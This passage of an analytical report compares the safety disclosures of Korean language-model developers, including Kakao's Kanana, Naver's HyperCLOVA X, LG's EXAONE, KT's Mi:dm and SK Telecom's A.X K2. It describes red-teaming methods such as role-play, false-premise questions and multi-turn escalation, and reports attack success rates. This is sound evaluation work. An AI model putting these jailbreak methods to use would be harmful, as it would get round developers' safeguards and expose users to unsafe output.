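The government's result is the closest available evidence, because Essence 1.5 came from the next generation. If Kakao reused the 96,000 safety examples, a good score would suggest that they had some effect, but Kakao could also have added better examples or changed the later training steps. MLex describes Essence 1.5 as multimodal, meaning it handles more than text, whereas the Essence of February 2025 was a text model.

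Kanana-2 is further removed from the models in the report. Kakao gave the small models a new tokenizer specialized for Korean and changed how they process long texts. Performance can also change considerably between generations. Kakao's *kanana-2-30b-a3b-thinking*, the model card for a larger Kanana-2 family, compares the new chat model with its Kanana 1.5 predecessor. The score for operating software over several turns rose from 11.38 to 35.38, while the MMLU score fell from 82.75 to 80.80. The older model's scores could not have been inferred from the newer one's, and safety scores may change just as much.

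The later results probably make the 2025 models look safer than they were. Kakao released its filters, helped build AssurAI and set up its test platform after the Kanana report, or at least without mentioning them in it, and a company that does more safety work tends to produce safer models. The larger Kanana-2 card still lists no safety benchmark among its dozens of scores, so the lack of them in the Kanana report fits a pattern among Kakao's model builders, while the safety team published its results separately.

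Outside researchers could settle part of the question by testing the Nano instruct model on AssurAI, since AssurAI and the model's weights are both public. Nano is between the two Kanana-2 models in size.

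## How other Korean developers report on safety

When Kakao published the Kanana report in February 2025, Naver and LG had already included safety results in their technical reports. KT, LG and SK Telecom have since published more, though almost all the scores come from tests the developers ran themselves.

### Naver's HyperCLOVA X report

The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) from NAVER Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's best-known search engine, has a full chapter on safety. It covers two chat models, the larger HCX-L and the smaller HCX-S. The chapter first lists what the models should not produce, including hate, stereotypes, advice on crime, private information and misinformation. The models should also not pose as humans with feelings, take sides on politics or religion, or give medical, legal or financial advice that could harm someone.

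Naver collected its safety training data through red teaming. An annotator chose a topic, such as illegal activities, and an attack method, such as role-play or a question with a false premise. The annotator then started the conversation with several HyperCLOVA X models at once and scored each reply from 0 to 7. The more helpful of two equally safe replies got the higher score. If no reply was perfect, the annotator wrote a better one. The conversation continued from the most harmful reply, for up to seven turns.

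Naver used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. It used the scores to create ranked pairs of answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the chat model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Naver told annotators to offer objective information within safe limits, or suggest an alternative, rather than simply refuse. Kakao's report does not include this kind of answer policy.

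Naver tested the models with 305 attack conversations that it had kept out of training. It had adapted the attacks from English prompts published by the American AI company Anthropic in 2022. The attack success rate was 5.93 percent for HCX-S and 7.42 percent for HCX-L, a gap of about five conversations, which could easily be chance. Naver gives no success rate for any other model, so it is hard to tell whether these rates are good.

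Naver's red teamers also attacked both models and OpenAI's GPT-4, then rated the replies from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). HCX-S averaged 4.21, about the same as GPT-4 at 4.23. HCX-L, the more capable of Naver's two models, averaged a less safe 3.82.

The order was reversed on KoBBQ, a test of social biases found in Korea. Some of its questions can't be answered from the given text, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. HCX-L did this 74 percent of the time and HCX-S only 40 percent, while guessing among the three options would give 33 percent. SOLAR, a model from the Korean company Upstage, scored 41 percent, although it scored 92 percent on similar questions in the English test that KoBBQ adapts. The questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that good results in English may not carry over to Korean. That makes it more important to know how many of Kakao's safety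 examples were in Korean.

Naver also published an unfavorable result for its models. It asked seven models to complete Korean internet comments, and Naver's two had the highest average toxicity scores. Naver said the scoring tool rates Korean text as more toxic than equivalent English text, and that the models with lower scores had ignored the context or written poor Korean. The second explanation may well be right, but the first can't easily explain the ranking, because Naver counted only Korean completions for every model.

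### LG's EXAONE 3.5 report

LG AI Research's *EXAONE 3.5* (2024) is the closest match to the Kanana report. LG published it two months earlier, and its models have 32, 7.8 and 2.4 billion parameters, close to the sizes of Kanana Flag, Essence and Nano.

LG's report has a section on responsible AI. LG assessed the models' ethical risks and identified discrimination, harmful content and deliberate misuse. It also checked the legal risks of each candidate dataset and removed sensitive data from those it used. But the report's account of fine-tuning and preference optimization mentions no safety examples. Kakao disclosed more about this part of training, giving the number and themes of its safety examples.

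LG tested the models on a Korean dataset from the Ministry of Science and ICT and the National Information Society Agency. Each of the 10,000 questions has five possible answers, and the model has to choose an acceptable one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model did so.

| Category | 2.4B | 7.8B | 32B | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 72.2 | 85.6 | 87.1 | 10,000 |
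| Hate | 72.2 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 3,663 |
| Bias | 67.4 | 83.5 | 86.0 | 2,710 |
| Sensitive topics | 74.0 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 2,501 |
| Illegal activity | 80.3 | 89.6 | 92.9 | 1,126 |

These scores look better than they are. Three of the five answers to each question are acceptable, so a model choosing at random would score 60 percent. We can correct for this by measuring how far each model gets from guessing to a perfect score:

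(accuracy − 60) / (100 − 60)

This gives 68 percent for the largest model, 64 percent for the middle one and 31 percent for the smallest. On questions about political bias, the smallest model scored 56.7 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Kanana Nano is about the same size and may have had similar trouble, but LG's results don't show whether it did.

The test measures only whether a model can recognize an acceptable answer, which is easier than writing one, and LG reports no scores for other companies' models. Still, a Korean safety test already existed and took little effort to run. Kakao had tested Kanana on KMMLU, which is also multiple-choice.

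The EXAONE 3.5 report describes no red teaming, but LG AI Research published red-teaming results for the model in a separate article, *Inclusive AI For Everyone's Benefit*. The *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics* (2025) describes how LG applies its ethical principles. Like Kakao, LG reports its safety work across several documents, so its technical report covers only part of it.

### What KT, LG and SK Telecom published later

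The telecommunications company KT built its Mi:dm 2.0 models much as Kakao built Kanana. It enlarged an 8-billion-parameter model to 11.5 billion and used pruning and distillation to make a small one with 2.3 billion. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) lists safety as one of six abilities that KT set out to improve after pre-training. KT also removed toxic web pages before pre-training, using a classifier trained on its own list of Korean toxicity and bias categories, while the Kanana team mentions no such filter.

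KT explains its testing in a separate document, the *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025). The report sorts risks into 11 categories and rates answers from 0 (safe) to 3 (most harmful). Its measures include the share of harmful prompts that get a safe answer and the share of harmless prompts that the model answers properly instead of refusing. Kakao's published scores for Kanana-2 have no equivalent of the second measure, which detects overcaution.

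Several people rate each answer independently, and KT checks their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

KT requires a kappa of at least 0.75 between raters and has the answers rated again if agreement falls below that. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, so it is 0.75 if raters agree 90 percent of the time and would agree 60 percent of the time by chance. KT's experts then review the ratings and compare them with the verdicts of two LLM judges. KT also uses red teaming to look for weaknesses, and it runs both KoBBQ and the government dataset that LG used.

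LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) includes much more about safety testing. LG names safety as one aim of the last training stage for K-EXAONE, a model with 236 billion parameters. To test the model, LG built a benchmark called KGC-Safety, with ten items for each of 226 kinds of risk. Some items are plain questions, while others are adversarial, multilingual or spread over several turns. LG wrote five criteria for each kind of risk, and an answer that violates any of them counts as unsafe.

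One group of items covers subjects that are sensitive in Korea. In one, a user suggests that people who fled North Korea aren't really citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. An answer fails if it denies that they are South Korean citizens with equal rights. Other items concern territorial disputes and propaganda that breaks South Korea's National Security Act. A foreign model could therefore lose points for an answer that would be legal and unremarkable elsewhere.

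LG also used WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on both tests, with each model reasoning before it answered.

| Model | KGC-Safety | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 85.5 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 58.0 | 62.8 |

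LG's model, K-EXAONE, ranks first on LG's own safety test and second on the public one, WildJailbreak, where it gave unsafe answers 10.1 percent of the time, more than five times as often as gpt-oss-120b. K-EXAONE may be better at handling Korean subjects, but LG also chose the risks covered by its own test and wrote the criteria.

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training in detail. The company assigned each safety prompt to one of 50 combinations of subject and task, each with its own written rules for a good answer. It then generated answers that followed these rules and removed any that were unsafe or refused too readily. In reinforcement learning, an LLM judge scored the model's replies to red-teaming prompts for informativeness as well as harm, so refusing was not enough to score well.

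A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, but SK Telecom fine-tuned it on about 83,000 safety examples, fewer than the 96,000 Kakao used for Kanana. Safety examples made up 0.9 percent of A.X K2's fine-tuning data, compared with 8 percent of Kanana's. SK Telecom used additional safety data in reinforcement learning, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the number of examples is a poor measure of the quality of safety training.

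SK Telecom tested A.X K2 with 224 adversarial prompts in Korean, written by its own annotators or collected at an internal red-teaming event. Most were conversations that built up to a harmful request over several turns, and the longest had 78 messages. SK Telecom ran the test with and without a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each attack succeeded.

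| Attack success rate (%) | A.X K2 | A.X K1 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 12.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 66.1 |
| With reasoning | 33.9 | 65.2 | 21.0 | 40.6 |

Without reasoning, A.X K2 was far safer than its predecessor, A.X K1, and safer than the two Chinese models. With reasoning, the success rate of attacks on A.X K2 rose from 12.1 to 33.9 percent, and Qwen3.5 was clearly safer. For prompts about malicious use, the rate rose from 15.8 to 52.6 percent. Reporting only the 12.1 percent figure would have been quite misleading, because SK Telecom ran most of its performance comparisons with reasoning switched on. The company acknowledges the problem and says it is working on it.

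### The reports side by side

The table compares these reports with Kakao's. It treats KT's two documents together because they cover different parts of the subject.

| Report | Safety training described? | Red teaming? | Safety scores? | Compared with other models? | Who ran the safety tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER Cloud, HyperCLOVA X (April 2024) | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most tests | Naver |
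| LG AI Research, EXAONE 3.5 (December 2024) | No, only data checks | Not in the report; results published separately | Yes | No | LG, on a government dataset |
| Kakao, Kanana (February 2025) | Number of examples and four themes | No | No | No | No tests reported |
| KT, Responsible AI, with Mi:dm 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | KT |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE (January 2026) | Briefly | Adversarial test prompts only | Yes | Yes | LG, partly on a public benchmark |
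| SK Telecom, A.X K2 (August 2026) | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes | Yes | SK Telecom |

Kanana is the only entry in the table without safety scores. It is fairest to compare it with the two earlier reports, because the later ones may reflect rising standards. Both earlier reports included scores, which makes it somewhat more likely that Kakao would have published good results if it had them. But two reports are weak evidence of a norm, and LG published its red-teaming results elsewhere. The table also covers only large companies, so smaller Korean developers may well publish as little as Kakao did.

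None of the reports includes a safety test run by an outside organization. SK Telecom took several performance scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, but ran the red-teaming test itself. Kakao later did better on outside testing than on the other questions, because the government tested Kanana Essence 1.5. Outside researchers from AssurAI also tested EXAONE 3.5.

### Why the scores can't be ranked across companies

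The reported failure rates are 3.9 percent for K-EXAONE on KGC-Safety, 5.93 percent for HCX-S and 12.1 percent for A.X K2 without reasoning, but comparing them would mostly show how the tests differ. Naver adapted prompts written to attack another company's models, while SK Telecom used conversations that its own staff had designed to gradually draw out unsafe answers. The judges and the definitions of a safe answer also differed. K-EXAONE's failure rate more than doubles when LG uses a different test.

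SK Telecom's test counts an attack as failed if the reply doesn't follow the instructions properly, so a garbled answer can count as safe. SK Telecom also trained A.X K2 on red-teaming prompts, which may have prepared it better than its competitors for this style of attack.

Comparisons within one test are more informative because every model faces the same prompts and judge, so the best evidence of progress is the improvement from A.X K1 to A.X K2 and from EXAONE 4.0 to K-EXAONE. Both comparisons also show how unsafe a recent model from a major developer could be. EXAONE 4.0 gave unsafe answers to 42 percent of the KGC-Safety items, although LG had been publishing safety results since at least EXAONE 3.5. Disclosure makes a model easier to judge but doesn't make it safe, so Kanana could have been as safe as its competitors despite Kakao's silence.

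### What was expected of Kakao

No law or public commitment required Kakao to publish safety scores in February 2025. The main international promise at the time was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Naver and Samsung signed, but Kakao did not. Signatories agreed to publish a framework for severe risks from their most advanced models, but not safety scores for each model, so signing would not have required Kakao to publish scores.

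Naver's AI Safety Framework, published in June 2024, covers two dangers: people losing control of AI and people misusing it. The commitments companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit can't explain why Naver's technical report covered safety so thoroughly, because the report came out a month before the summit. LG, like Kakao, didn't sign them, but it still published safety scores.

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, eleven months after the Kanana report. Its safety duties, which include assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Kanana Flag used about 5.2 × 10²³, roughly 190 times less. LG puts K-EXAONE's pre-training at 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations. A.X K2 took about 1.7 × 10²⁴, by the rule of thumb used for Kanana and counting only the 33 billion parameters active for each token.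 None of the three models reaches the compute threshold for the Act's safety duties.
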